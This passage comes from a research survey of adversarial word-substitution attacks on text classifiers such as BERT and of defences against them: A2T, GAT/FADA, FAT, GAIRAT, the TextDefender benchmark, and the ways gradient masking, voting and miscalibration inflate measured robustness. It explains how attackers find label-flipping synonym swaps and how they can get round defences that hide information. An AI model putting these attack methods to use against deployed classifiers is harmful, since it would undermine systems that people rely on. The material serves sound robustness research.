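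1. Replace each word in turn with an "unknown" token, and select the word whose removal most lowers the probability of the correct label.
2. Compute the text's vector t and use DeepFool, an algorithm from image research, to find a nearby boundary point b. DeepFool treats the boundary as flat, steps to it, and repeats the calculation from the new point.
3. For each WordNet synonym of the selected word, compute the vector t′ of the altered text.
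4. Project each move t′ − t onto the direction from t to b, and keep the synonym that makes the most progress.

If b − t is (0.6, 0.8), the boundary is 1 unit away. One synonym moves the text by (0.7, −0.1) and another by (0.2, 0.5). The first move is longer, but its projection onto b − t is 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.34, while the second's is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.52. The attack chooses the second synonym and searches for the boundary again from the new text. In one film review, changing "great" to "smashing" cut the distance to the boundary from 1.56 to 0.01, and changing "definitely" to "unquestionably" moved the text across it.

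The table compares the attack with PWWS, which also uses WordNet.

| Data and network | Geometry: success | Geometry: words replaced | PWWS: success | PWWS: words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 96.1% | 3.2% | 89.0% | 3.6% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 99.1% | 3.0% | 84.1% | 3.8% |
| News, convolutional | 86.5% | 16.3% | 86.0% | 10.0% |
| News, LSTM | 87.1% | 14.9% | 79.9% | 15.3% |

On IMDB, the geometric choice gave more successes with fewer swaps. On news, attacking the convolutional network took many more swaps for almost the same success rate. Some of the news swaps may also have changed the meaning of the stories, since human accuracy fell from 90% on the originals to 81% on the altered versions, compared with a drop from 92% to 90% on IMDB.

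This attack uses geometry to guide the search, but it saves less computation than the first-order estimate would because it still runs the encoder on every synonym of the selected word and recalculates the importance of the remaining words in every round. Meng and Wattenhofer found both PWWS and their own attack too slow to run on the full test sets, but they attributed PWWS's slowness to its code and gave no timings.

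They also limit the attack to models with context-independent embeddings, where a word has the same vector in every sentence, and leave BERT to future work. The obstacle to using it on BERT may be more practical than fundamental, because DeepFool and the projection need only a text vector and a final layer, and a fine-tuned BERT has both.

### A2T: a discrete attack cheap enough for training

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) introduces A2T ("attacking to training"), which keeps most of TextFooler but replaces the parts that need the most computation. A2T ranks words by the size of the loss gradient at each one instead of deleting each word in turn. Computing the gradients takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the text is. A2T still tests substitutes by running the classifier, so a ranking error can waste queries but cannot make it count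 a failed swap as a success.

TextFooler's sentence encoder can take up to 9 GB of graphics memory. A2T also replaces this encoder with one based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, that needs a tenth as much. Yoo and Qi timed three attacks on a BERT classifier using 1,000 IMDB reviews.

| Attack | Seconds |
|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17,268 |
| TextFooler with gradient ranking | 8,760 |
| A2T | 5,988 |

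The ranking alone halves the time. Some of the remaining saving may come from A2T considering only 20 candidates per word and changing at most 10% of the words, rather than from the new encoder.

The weakness of gradient ranking is that a large gradient shows that the loss is sensitive to a word, but not that any synonym lies in a harmful direction. Yoo and colleagues compared it with ranking by deletion and with a random order in their benchmark of search methods. For BERT on Yelp reviews with counter-fitted candidates, gradient ranking succeeded on 33.2% of texts with 55 queries, deletion on 33.7% with 189, and random order on 29.9% with 61. On sentence pairs with HowNet candidates, gradient ranking succeeded on 68.4%, compared with 82.6% for random order.

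To make training practical, A2T also generates adversarial texts once per epoch instead of once per batch, limits each attack to 200 queries, and stops when it has adversarial versions of 20% of the training texts. Attacking more of the training texts did not make the model more robust.

The search is still slow. Training on 20,000 IMDB reviews requires 4,000 successful attacks per epoch. At A2T's 42.9% success rate against ordinary BERT, this would take about 9,300 attempts, or 15 hours at the speed in the table. The query limit would shorten this time, but a more robust model would lengthen it because more attempts would fail. Yang and colleagues estimate that PGD training takes about two hours per IMDB epoch, though possibly on different hardware.

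The next table shows attack success rates and clean accuracy for BERT before and after A2T training. SNLI is a set of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether the first sentence implies or contradicts the second.

| Dataset | A2T succeeds | TextFooler succeeds | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 42.9% → 12.7% | 85.0% → 66.0% | 94.0% → 94.5% |
| Short film reviews | 20.9% → 13.2% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 85.4% → 85.6% |
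| Yelp | 25.4% → 11.5% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 96.3% → 96.7% |
| SNLI | 53.3% → 15.6% | 97.5% → 92.2% | 90.3% → 90.2% |

Training with A2T kept clean accuracy and protected the model well against A2T attacks, but much less against TextFooler, except on IMDB. This is probably because A2T allows only a few swaps with very close synonyms, so the model never trains on the looser swaps that TextFooler makes.

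Widening the choice of words did not solve this. A variant that takes candidate words from BERT's predictions lowered clean accuracy on all four datasets and raised TextFooler's success rate on Yelp to 67.7%. Yoo and Qi suspect that BERT often suggests words that change a text's meaning, so the model trains on wrong labels.

### One step on the embeddings

In their 2024 work on fast adversarial training, Yang and colleagues replaced the word search with one gradient step on the embeddings, starting from the previous epoch's direction. Five-step PGD for 10 epochs and one-step training for 30 epochs both need 60 backward passes per text.

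The comparison below gives both methods this equal budget, which Yang and colleagues calculated from the number of passes, not from timed runs. The results are for BERT on 800 attacked IMDB reviews.

| Training | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.0% | 24.5% | 20.3% |
| PGD, 10 epochs | 95.0% | 26.3% | 21.3% |
| One step, random start, 30 epochs | 94.9% | 67.3% | 49.8% |
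| One step, previous direction, 30 epochs | 95.0% | 70.8% | 55.1% |
| Same, new perturbation every third epoch | 94.8% | 64.0% | 43.1% |

The previous direction adds only 3.5 points under TextFooler, so most of the gain has other sources. The extra epochs probably contribute a lot, since robustness rose quickly early in training and levelled off around 30 epochs. A 30-epoch PGD run would show how much they contribute, but Yang and colleagues did not include one.

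They also copied the first two rows from an earlier paper, and the PGD result looks weak. The copied figure for PGD on news stories under TextFooler is 37.2%, while Li and colleagues measured up to 45.2% in their benchmark. The one-step method reached 62.3% on the news stories, so a stronger PGD baseline would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

The last row of the table shows a version that reuses each perturbation for three epochs and needs two-thirds as many backward passes. However, it has to store the perturbations. With an average of 268 words per review and 768 numbers per word, the perturbations for 25,000 reviews contain about five billion numbers. The main method needs to store only the signs of these numbers.

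Yang and colleagues tested whether training on gradient steps also protects against attackers who use gradients themselves. They used GBDA, an attack that searches for harmful words using the model's gradients. It reduced ordinary BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 0.4%, but the one-step model still scored 46.8%.

### Real sentences or cheap points

Discrete search produces sentences that an attacker could submit. Continuous search requires less computation, but Su and colleagues point out that its results may lie far from any valid text.

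Ebrahimi and colleagues trained two versions of their character-level news classifier to compare the methods, one with FGM on the character embeddings and one on real character flips. To save time, they made all the flips for a text together after a single backward pass.

| Training | Error on clean text | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.3% | 98.2% |
| Random flips | 8.6% | 95.6% |
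| FGM on embeddings | 8.0% | 87.4% |
| HotFlip flips | 7.7% | 69.3% |

Real flips gave the best results on both measures, although the attacker also used flips, which favoured that version.

Results on IMDB show that training examples need not be real sentences to protect against real word swaps. A2T training lowered TextFooler's success rate against BERT from 85% to 66%. The accuracies for the one-step method, which uses no synonym list, imply a fall from about 74% to about 25%. The two papers used different settings, and A2T trained for only four epochs, so the comparison does not show that continuous search is always better.

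A developer can also combine the two. GAT generates real adversarial texts once, before training, and then runs a gradient search on their embeddings.

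## How does training near the decision boundary work?

GAT trains on texts that a classifier still gets right but would get wrong after one more word swap. The idea comes from image recognition, where two earlier methods used the decision boundary to choose or weight training examples.

### Stopping just past the boundary

PGD takes a fixed number of steps, even if the model already misclassifies the image. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argue that this makes training needlessly hard. Once an image has crossed the decision boundary, further steps can move it close to unaltered images of another class. The model then has to give neighbouring points different labels, which lowers its accuracy on unaltered images.

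Their method, friendly adversarial training (FAT), looks for the least harmful perturbation that still fools the model. If ℓ(x′, y) is the loss on a perturbed image x′ with correct label y, FAT minimises

ℓ(x′, y), subject to ℓ(x′, y) − min_k ℓ(x′, k) ≥ ρ,

over all x′ in the ball around the original image. Here k runs over the labels and ρ is a small margin. The condition means that the model prefers some wrong label to the correct one by at least ρ. If no image in the ball meets it, FAT uses the one with the highest loss, as PGD would.

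FAT runs PGD until the model misclassifies the image, then takes τ more steps. If an image crosses the decision boundary on the fourth of ten possible steps, the search ends after four steps with τ = 0 and after five with τ = 1. Zhang and colleagues found that clean accuracy falls as τ rises, while robustness improves at first and levels off at about two extra steps. Stopping early also reduces computation, but by less as training proceeds, because a more robust model takes more steps to fool.

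On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, FAT had a clean accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 87.3% for ordinary PGD training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, FAT scored 46.1% and PGD training 45.8%. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) later reported a less favourable result for FAT under a stronger PGD attack. Comparing the best model from each training run, FAT scored 46.1% and PGD training 51.3%, although the models from the end of training were only 0.3 points apart. FAT's higher clean accuracy may therefore come with some loss of robustness.

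### Weighting images by the steps they take to cross

The same 2020 paper proposes GAIRAT, which keeps the full PGD search but gives more weight to images near the boundary. Networks large enough to fit every ordinary training image still could not fit the adversarial versions within 100 epochs. This motivated the method, on the reasoning that if capacity is scarce, training should use it on the images that are easiest to attack.

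GAIRAT estimates an image's distance from the boundary by κ, the smallest number of PGD steps that makes the model misclassify it. If K is the maximum number of steps, the image's loss gets the weight

w = ½ [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))],

which GAIRAT divides by the total for the batch. With K = 10 and λ = 0, an image that crosses after four steps has a weight of 0.88 before this division, one that takes six steps has 0.12, and one that survives all ten has 0.00005. In the experiments, all images had equal weight for the first 30 epochs, because the boundary of a barely trained model says little about which images are hard.

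GAIRAT scored 53.76% on CIFAR-10 under the 20-step PGD attack, seven points more than ordinary PGD training, and lost only about one point of clean accuracy. But in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) removed the whole advantage with a small change to the attack, multiplying the network's logits (the raw scores it converts into probabilities) by 10 while searching for the perturbation.

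| Training | 20-step PGD | Same attack, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| FAT | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

An attacker can choose whichever version works better, so the lower figure in each row is the relevant measure of robustness. By that measure, GAIRAT is the least robust of the three.

Multiplying all the logits by 10 can't change the predicted label, because their order stays the same. It does change the gradient that the attacker follows. If z_k is the logit for class k, p_k its probability and y the correct class, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is

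Σ_k p_k (∇z_k − ∇z_y).

The attack moves the image towards each wrong class in proportion to that class's probability. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 1.0, its strongest rival has 0.8 and the other eight classes have 0.5 each. The strongest rival then has only 14% of the probability that goes to wrong classes, so the attack pushes the image in nine directions. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the rival's share to 72%, and the attack then moves the image mostly towards the nearest wrong class.

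Hitaj and colleagues call the fault gradient masking, meaning that the attacker can't get useful gradients from the model even though it isn't robust. They trace it to the weights, which bias the network towards some images at the expense of others. The scores for the images with low weights would probably stay fairly even, as in the example, because training does little to separate them. In the two other methods, the scores are presumably further apart already, and multiplying them flattens the gradient instead. Running PGD for 200 small steps had barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so adding steps would not have exposed the problem.

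GAT doesn't weight its examples, so it avoids this fault. But like GAIRAT, it uses the progress of an attack to measure distance.

### The experiment that motivated GAT

Zhu and colleagues wanted to know at what point adversarial texts start to harm a classifier. They fine-tuned a base model on SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews, and attacked the training sentences by swapping words. They then trained a second model only on the altered sentences, each with its correct label.

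The second model reached nearly 100% accuracy on the altered sentences but only about 15% on ordinary test sentences. Restoring the last swapped word in every sentence and training again raised test accuracy to about 93%, the same as with the original training set.

They concluded that adversarial texts become harmful when they cross the decision boundary. A text with its last swap undone lies just on the correct side, so they called it a friendly adversarial example. The term comes from FAT, but there it describes images that the model gets wrong. Zhu and colleagues describe the difference as small.

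FAT trains on images that have crossed the boundary, plus those that the search failed to move across it, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 89.3%. So crossing the boundary can't be harmful in itself, and something else about the SST-2 experiment must explain the 15%.

### A rule learned in reverse

With two labels, guessing gives about 50% accuracy. A model that scores 15% would score 85% with all its answers reversed, so it has learned much about sentiment but swapped the labels. Training on confusing or badly placed examples would more likely push accuracy towards 50%.

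The way the training set was built may explain these results. An attack succeeds when the base model gives the wrong label, so every successful adversarial text is labeled with the opposite of the base model's answer. Reversing the base model's answers therefore fits the entire training set. A base model with 92% accuracy on test sentences would score 8% with its answers reversed, not far from the 15% observed. The friendly texts have the same labels the base model gives them, so copying its answers fits them perfectly and should give about 92% accuracy on test sentences.

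The second model was not given the base model's answers, so it would have to recover the rule from the texts. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can do something similar with images. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it reached 63.1% accuracy, labelled the training images with its predictions, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these mislabelled images scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set, where guessing gives 10%, so it had recovered much of what the first network had learned.

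Wallace was responding to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which argued that adversarial perturbations contain real cues for the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 image slightly so that a standard network mistook it for another class, then labelled it as that class, so the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images scored 63.3% on ordinary images when the wrong classes were random, and 43.7% when they followed a fixed pattern, such as labelling every dog a cat. With the fixed pattern, a network that relied on what the images visibly showed would have learned to call ordinary dogs cats.

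Word swaps can also supply such cues. An attacker tries to fool the classifier by putting words with negative associations, such as "crafty", into positive reviews, and words with positive associations into negative ones. A model trained only on these altered reviews can learn that negative-sounding words indicate a positive review. That rule is wrong for most ordinary sentences.

This is probably how the second model learned to reverse the first, but it leaves a puzzle about the last word. The TextFooler attack of Jin and colleagues picks its final swap for closeness in meaning, so the last word may not be the strongest misleading cue, and any earlier cues remain in the friendly text. If cues alone determined the outcome, we would expect the earlier ones to do at least some harm.

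One possible answer is that many of the friendly texts contained no swaps. If an attack succeeds with a single swap, undoing it restores the original sentence. SST-2 sentences average 17 words by the paper's count, and Zhu and colleagues let attackers change at most 15% of the words when testing their defences, or two or three in a sentence of that length. If the attack on the training set had a similar limit, a large share of the friendly texts may have been unmodified training sentences, but the paper does not report that share.

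A better experiment would use only texts with several swaps and undo a different one each time. If restoring an early word also brings the text back across the boundary and gives 93%, the text's position matters more than the particular word. Training on texts that fool some other model but not the base model would help separate the effect of the cues from the effect of the reversed labels.

The 15% figure also applies only to training on adversarial texts alone. When Zhu and colleagues added such texts to the original training set, clean accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 92.4% without them. The original sentences keep the model from learning the reversed rule, so the normal use of adversarial data augmentation does not cause a collapse like the one in the motivating experiment.

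### FADA, line by line

Friendly adversarial data augmentation (FADA) makes the restored texts. It needs a text, its correct label, a trained base model and a word-substitution attack.

1. Set the output to the original text, and record that no word has been swapped yet.
2. Attack the text. Keep the adversarial version, the original form of the last word that the attack swapped, and that word's position.
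3. If the attack swapped nothing, return the original text.
4. Otherwise, put the original word back in its position and return the result.

Take the invented review "A funny and touching film about a strange family", with illustrative probabilities from the base model.

| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| A funny and touching film about a strange family | 0.96 |
| A comical and touching film about a strange family | 0.84 |
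| A comical and emotional film about a strange family | 0.61 |
| A comical and emotional film about a weird family | 0.38 |

The third swap flips the label, so the attack stops. FADA has stored the word "strange" and position 8. It replaces "weird" with "strange" and returns the text in the third row, still labelled positive.

A greedy attack such as TextFooler stops at the first success, so the base model must have classified the text correctly before the last word swap. This isn't guaranteed for a genetic attack, because it can change several words at once, and undoing one swap may leave the text misclassified.

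FADA gives its output the full label "positive", even though the base model gives that label a probability of only 61%. *Enhancing Effectiveness and Robustness in a Low-Resource Regime via Decision-Boundary-aware Data Augmentation* (2024) instead trains on generated texts near the boundary with soft labels, which divide the probability between the classes. The resulting model was more robust to TextFooler and PWWS than the alternatives it was compared with, on film reviews and on a second dataset. The paper says this agrees with Zhu and colleagues' results, but it attributes the improvement to lower confidence. Soft labels can make a model less confident wherever the texts lie, so the result is only weak evidence that training near the boundary helps.

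### From friendly texts to GAT

Besides the usual gradient search from the original text, GAT starts one from the friendly text, on the theory that a search beginning near the boundary needs fewer steps. Zhu and colleagues express this by splitting the perturbation into two parts, δ_l for the word swaps and δ_s for the gradient steps. The search for the worst case becomes

max_{‖δ_l + δ_s‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(X + δ_l + δ_s), y).

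FADA fixes the first part. If X_f = X + δ_l is the friendly text's embeddings, only the second part is left to find:

max_{‖δ_s‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(X_f + δ_s), y).

The two problems have different limits, although the paper presents the second as a reformulation of the first. If the swaps move the embeddings by a distance of 5 and ε is 1, the second problem allows a total distance of up to 6, which the first forbids. The looser limit helps the defence, since real swaps often move a text further than ε. The word-level part takes the search to a combination of real words, and the gradient part then explores the space around it.

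In the ideal version of GAT, FADA attacks the current model for every batch. The gradient search then perturbs the original texts and the new friendly ones, and the model trains on both. This would be very slow, because an attack on an SST-2 sentence takes about 73 runs of the model. Attacking all 67,349 training sentences would take almost five million runs per epoch.

The version that Zhu and colleagues tested makes the friendly texts once:

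1. Fine-tune a base model on the original training set.
2. Run FADA on every training text and store the results.
3. Train the final model on the original and friendly texts, using a method such as FGM or FreeLB++ to perturb the embeddings of both against the current weights.

The loss in the third step is

L = L_CE(X, Y) + L_CE(X̃, Y) + L_CE(X̃_f, Y),

where L_CE is the usual classification loss, Y is the labels, X̃ is the perturbed originals and X̃_f is the perturbed friendly texts. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.96 for an original text, 0.80 for its perturbed version and 0.45 for the perturbed friendly version. The three losses are 0.04, 0.22 and 0.80, so the last supplies three-quarters of the total. Texts near the boundary therefore tend to have more influence on training without any explicit weights.

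In this example, the perturbed friendly text is on the wrong side of the boundary. This should be common in GAT, because the search starts close to the boundary and moves towards higher loss. GAT keeps its clean accuracy close to that of ordinary training, even though the reasoning behind the motivating experiment suggests that such texts should be harmful. This is probably because GAT also trains on the original texts and recalculates the gradient part as the model changes, so no fixed reversed rule fits the training data.

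### How near is one swap?

The "geometry" in GAT's name refers to closeness to the decision boundary, but the method never measures distance. A friendly text is near the boundary only in the sense that one particular swap makes the base model misclassify it. If that swap moves the text a long way, the text may be far from the boundary.

Meng and Wattenhofer's measurements of their own geometric attack show how large the variation can be. Their paper gives the distance from each of six texts' vectors to the boundary after every swap. The table shows how far each text was from the boundary one swap before its label flipped, which is where FADA would leave it.

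| Text | Swaps to flip the label | Original distance | Distance one swap before the flip | Probability of correct label at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review 1 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 62.6% |
| Film review 2 | 2 | 1.56 | 0.01 | 50.1% |
| Film review 3 | 1 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 99.4% |
| News story 1 | 2 | 2.65 | 0.34 | 68.0% |
| News story 2 | 1 | 2.64 | 2.64 | 99.8% |
| News story 3 | 1 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 98.2% |

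Three of the six texts flipped after a single swap, so their friendly versions would be the originals, which the model classified correctly with at least 98% confidence. In film review 3, changing "tedious" to "wordy" was enough. These are chosen examples from LSTM networks, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens with BERT on SST-2. They do show that a text one swap away from flipping can be almost on the boundary or as far from it as the original text.

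An input with a predicted probability close to 50% can still be far from the decision boundary. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun et al., 2023) distinguishes the gap between the scores of the correct label and its strongest rival from the margin, which is the distance from the input to the nearest point on the boundary. When the gap is small, the margin is roughly the gap divided by its slope, which is how steeply the gap changes as the input changes. A gap of 0.2 puts the boundary about 0.1 away if the slope is 2, but about 2 away if the slope is 0.1.

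Xu and colleagues make a similar criticism of GAIRAT's step count. PGD maximises the loss rather than searching for the nearest point on the boundary, so its step count measures distance only indirectly. Their method trains on an estimate of the margin and penalises small margins most. On CIFAR-10 and a larger image set, they report better robustness than the leading defences they compared it with. A text version could measure each friendly example's distance from the boundary and discard those that are not close.

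### The boundary moves

FADA finds texts near the base model's boundary, but GAT uses them to train another model, whose boundary is different and changes with every update. A text that the base model would misclassify after one swap may soon be far from the boundary of the model being trained.

Xu and colleagues measured this movement for images. They define the speed of the boundary relative to an image as the rate at which the image's margin grows. If φ is the gap between the scores, x̂ is the nearest boundary point and θ′ is the direction and rate at which the weights change, the speed is

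s = ∇_θ φ(x̂) · θ′ / ‖∇_x φ(x̂)‖.

The top of the fraction is how fast the update raises the gap at the boundary point, and the bottom is how steeply the gap varies across the input space. If the gap rises at a rate of 0.02 and the slope is 0.5, the boundary moves away from the image at a speed of 0.04. A negative speed means the boundary is moving toward the image.

In one experiment, two partly trained networks, one with ordinary training and one already fairly robust, each received one update of PGD training. The boundary moved closer to 28.8% of the correctly classified images whose margins were smaller than the attacker's limit in the first network, and 29.4% in the second. The update was computed on those same images, so even training directly on a vulnerable example does not guarantee that its margin will grow. There is even less reason to expect examples made for an earlier model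 to be near the current boundary.

Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, compared adversarial texts generated once against a trained model with texts generated during training against the current model. On SST-2, IMDB and a set of yes-or-no questions, generating new texts throughout training gave clearly higher accuracy under attack but took much more computation. The texts generated once did no better than four to eight random synonym versions of each training text, which required no attack and cut training time to about a tenth.

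The result suggests that the ideal version of GAT would be more robust than the static one. It also raises the question of whether friendly texts are better than random synonym swaps, which take less computation and need no base model. Zhu and colleagues compared friendly texts with ordinary adversarial texts and with no added texts, but not with random swaps. GAT's training examples become outdated less than the fixed texts in Ivgi and Berant's experiment, because only the word swaps are fixed and the gradient part is computed from the current model.

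Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that static friendly texts could lead to failure because the boundary changes continuously during training, and say they accepted this risk to save computation. The other limitation they list is that GAT's gradient search takes all its steps even after the text has crossed the boundary. They suggest stopping the search at the crossing, as FAT does, but leave this to future work.

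## How is robustness measured, and when do the numbers mislead?

Dong and colleagues reported that BERT trained with ASCC kept 70.2% accuracy on IMDB under a genetic attack that used the defender's synonym list. Li and colleagues reported 11.0% for the same defence and dataset under BERT-Attack, which did not use that list. A robustness figure depends on the attack, the limits on the attacker and the form of the model's output, and any of these can change the figure more than the defence does.

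### The TextDefender benchmark

Li and colleagues built TextDefender, their 2021 benchmark, to compare eleven defences of BERT under the same conditions. Almost any model fails if the attacker can change every word, so they set four limits:

- **Similarity.** A sentence encoder must give the altered text a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original.
- **Synonyms.** The attacker can try at most 50 replacements per word.
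- **Words changed.** The attacker can change at most 30% of the words on AGNEWS and 10% on IMDB, or about 13 words in an average news story and 20 in an average review.
- **Queries.** The attacker can run the model at most 50 times per word of text. The limit is 2,200 queries for an average news story and 10,400 for an average review.

They took the similarity limit from the TextFooler paper. To set the limits on synonyms per word and the share of words changed, they ran five greedy attacks on undefended BERT, raising one limit at a time. Accuracy under attack fell as the synonym lists grew, but hardly fell further beyond 50 synonyms. They chose the share of changed words in the same way. These two limits therefore mark where attackers stop gaining much, which may be well past the point where readers stop accepting the changes.

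The query limit is roughly the number of queries a greedy attack needs to try every synonym of every word once. Li and colleagues tried two more thorough searches, the genetic and particle swarm attacks, but found them very slow and weak under this limit, so the ranking covers only greedy attacks.

The defender has no access to the attacker's synonym list, which matters greatly for DNE and ASCC. The table gives clean accuracy, accuracy under TextFooler, and the lowest accuracy across TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. Each attack used 1,000 test texts.

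| Defence | AGNEWS: clean | TextFooler | Lowest of three | IMDB: clean | TextFooler | Lowest of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |
| ADA | 94.4% | 38.6% | 38.6% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 37.9% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 18.0% |
| MixADA | 94.3% | 37.5% | 36.4% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.6% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 31.8% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
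| InfoBERT | 95.1% | 31.8% | 31.8% | 92.0% | 19.2% | 11.3% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 31.6% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| TA-VAT | 94.8% | 31.0% | 31.0% | 93.0% | 28.2% | 19.2% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 28.2% | 90.4% | 28.0% | 26.5% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 28.2% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 24.8% | 93.2% | 26.0% | 18.9% |
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 19.1% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.3% |

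Adversarial data augmentation (ADA) adds successful adversarial texts to the training set, and MixADA also blends pairs of training examples. TA-VAT and InfoBERT are variants of adversarial training on embeddings.

SAFER and RanMASK are the certified defences in the ranking. Both classify many random versions of a text and combine the results. RanMASK makes each version by hiding random words, and on AGNEWS it hides 90% of the words. Any one word is then visible in only about a tenth of the versions, so changing it can affect only about a tenth of the predictions. This bound makes a certificate possible. However, the table reports accuracy under particular attacks, which doesn't guarantee robustness to other attacks.

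FreeLB++ is first in every column, but its lead depends on the attack. Under TextFooler on AGNEWS, it is 12.9 points ahead of the next defence. If the attacker chooses whichever attack works best, the lead shrinks to 3.2 points on AGNEWS and 1.4 on IMDB, each with a sampling error of about 2 points. Under BERT-Attack on AGNEWS, six other defences beat FreeLB++.

The ranking also compares a tuned FreeLB++ with a weakly configured PGD. Without its norm limit, PGD scored at least 45.2% on AGNEWS under both TextFooler and BERT-Attack, while FreeLB++ scored 41.8% under BERT-Attack. So the ranking is weak evidence that FreeLB++ is the best way to search a larger region.

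### Averages and votes

SAFER and RanMASK can combine their predictions by averaging the scores from all the random versions, as in the ranking, or by counting one vote per version and reporting each label's share of the votes. Li and colleagues compared averaging with voting on AGNEWS under TextFooler.

| Defence | Averaged scores | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 21.5% | 68.6% |
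| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 37.9% | 47.9% |

Voting left clean accuracy unchanged. The second defence seems to beat every defence in the ranking when it uses voting, but with averaged scores it is barely better than undefended BERT, which scores 19.1%.

Most of this gain comes from withholding information from the attacker. Suppose 100 versions of a review each give "positive" a probability of about 0.90, and a harmful swap lowers this to about 0.70. With averaging, the score falls from 0.90 to 0.70, so the attacker keeps the swap. With voting, all 100 versions still choose "positive", so the attacker sees a score of 1.00 before and after the swap. A greedy attack skips a word when no replacement lowers the score, so it discards swaps that would have helped. Hiding 90% of the words probably makes the versions disagree more often, which would explain why voting withholds less information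 in the last row.

Voting may still be worth using in a real system, since an attacker would face the same obstacle. But an attacker with a copy of the system could search for an attack using averaged scores and then submit it to the voting version, which should usually predict the same label. Li and colleagues advise researchers to report averaged scores because no effective attack on voting had been published.

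### Defences that the attacker never meets

A defence can also look strong because the attacker searched for adversarial examples using a model without that defence. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on texts with random synonym swaps. At test time, they classified eight randomly altered versions of each text and added up the logits. On AGNEWS, the training lowered TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4%, and the test-time step lowered it further to 3.9%.

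Hauser and colleagues applied their test-time step only to texts that TextFooler had already altered to fool the model without it. An attacker who queries the whole system would see the step's effects and search for changes that still fool the model. SAFER uses a similar idea, and when Li and colleagues ran TextFooler against the complete system, the attack succeeded on 50.3% of texts, even though the defender had the attacker's synonym list. The two studies differ in other ways, but a gap this large suggests that Hauser and colleagues' figure of 3.9% is far too low. They acknowledge the problem and expect the combined system to remain hard to attack, but they did not test this.

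### How extreme confidence blocks the search

A model can hide its weakness without any voting or random versions. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, changed only how confident a classifier appeared. A classifier computes a logit z_c for each label c and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. Adding a temperature T gives

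p_c = exp(z_c / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T).

A temperature of T = 1 gives the usual probabilities. A lower temperature pushes the largest probability towards 1, and a higher one makes the probabilities more equal. Neither changes the predicted label, so clean accuracy stays the same.

The next table follows an invented positive review with two possible labels. The gap is the logit for "positive" minus the logit for "negative".

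| Text | Gap | "Positive" at T = 1 | "Positive" at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| One swap | 2.0 | 0.881 | 1.000 |
| Two swaps | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.993 |
| Three swaps | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.007 |

The attacker can tell from the score that the first swap helps at T = 1, but at T = 0.1 the score does not visibly change, so the swap looks no better than a useless one.

Raina and colleagues describe the result as a very noisy signal. With two labels, the noise comes from rounding. A lower temperature never changes which of two texts has the higher probability, so with perfect arithmetic TextFooler would make the same choices at any temperature. But in the usual 32-bit format, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once the gap divided by T exceeds about 17. The first two rows in the last column are then identical, so the attack cannot rank them.

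This fits their comparison of TextFooler's word importance rankings on the same model with and without the extreme temperature. The average rank correlation was 0.29, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The main experiments used DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. Raising the model's confidence at test time increased its accuracy under TextFooler from 17.82% to 54.35%. On AGNEWS, the same change increased accuracy from 31.6% to 84.8%, higher than any defence in the TextDefender ranking. Since the weights are the same, every text that fools the original model also fools the overconfident one, but the attack finds fewer of them.

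Very low confidence had a smaller effect. When the model's predicted probabilities for both labels were close to 50%, its accuracy was 21.0% under TextFooler. Under DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, its accuracy was 32.2%, compared with 20.1% for the ordinary model.

### Training that causes overconfidence by accident

Developers can create this illusion unintentionally. Raina and colleagues noticed it with DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training that combines gradients from several perturbations. The DDi-AT model gave its predicted label an average probability of 99.97%, compared with 97.08% after ordinary training.

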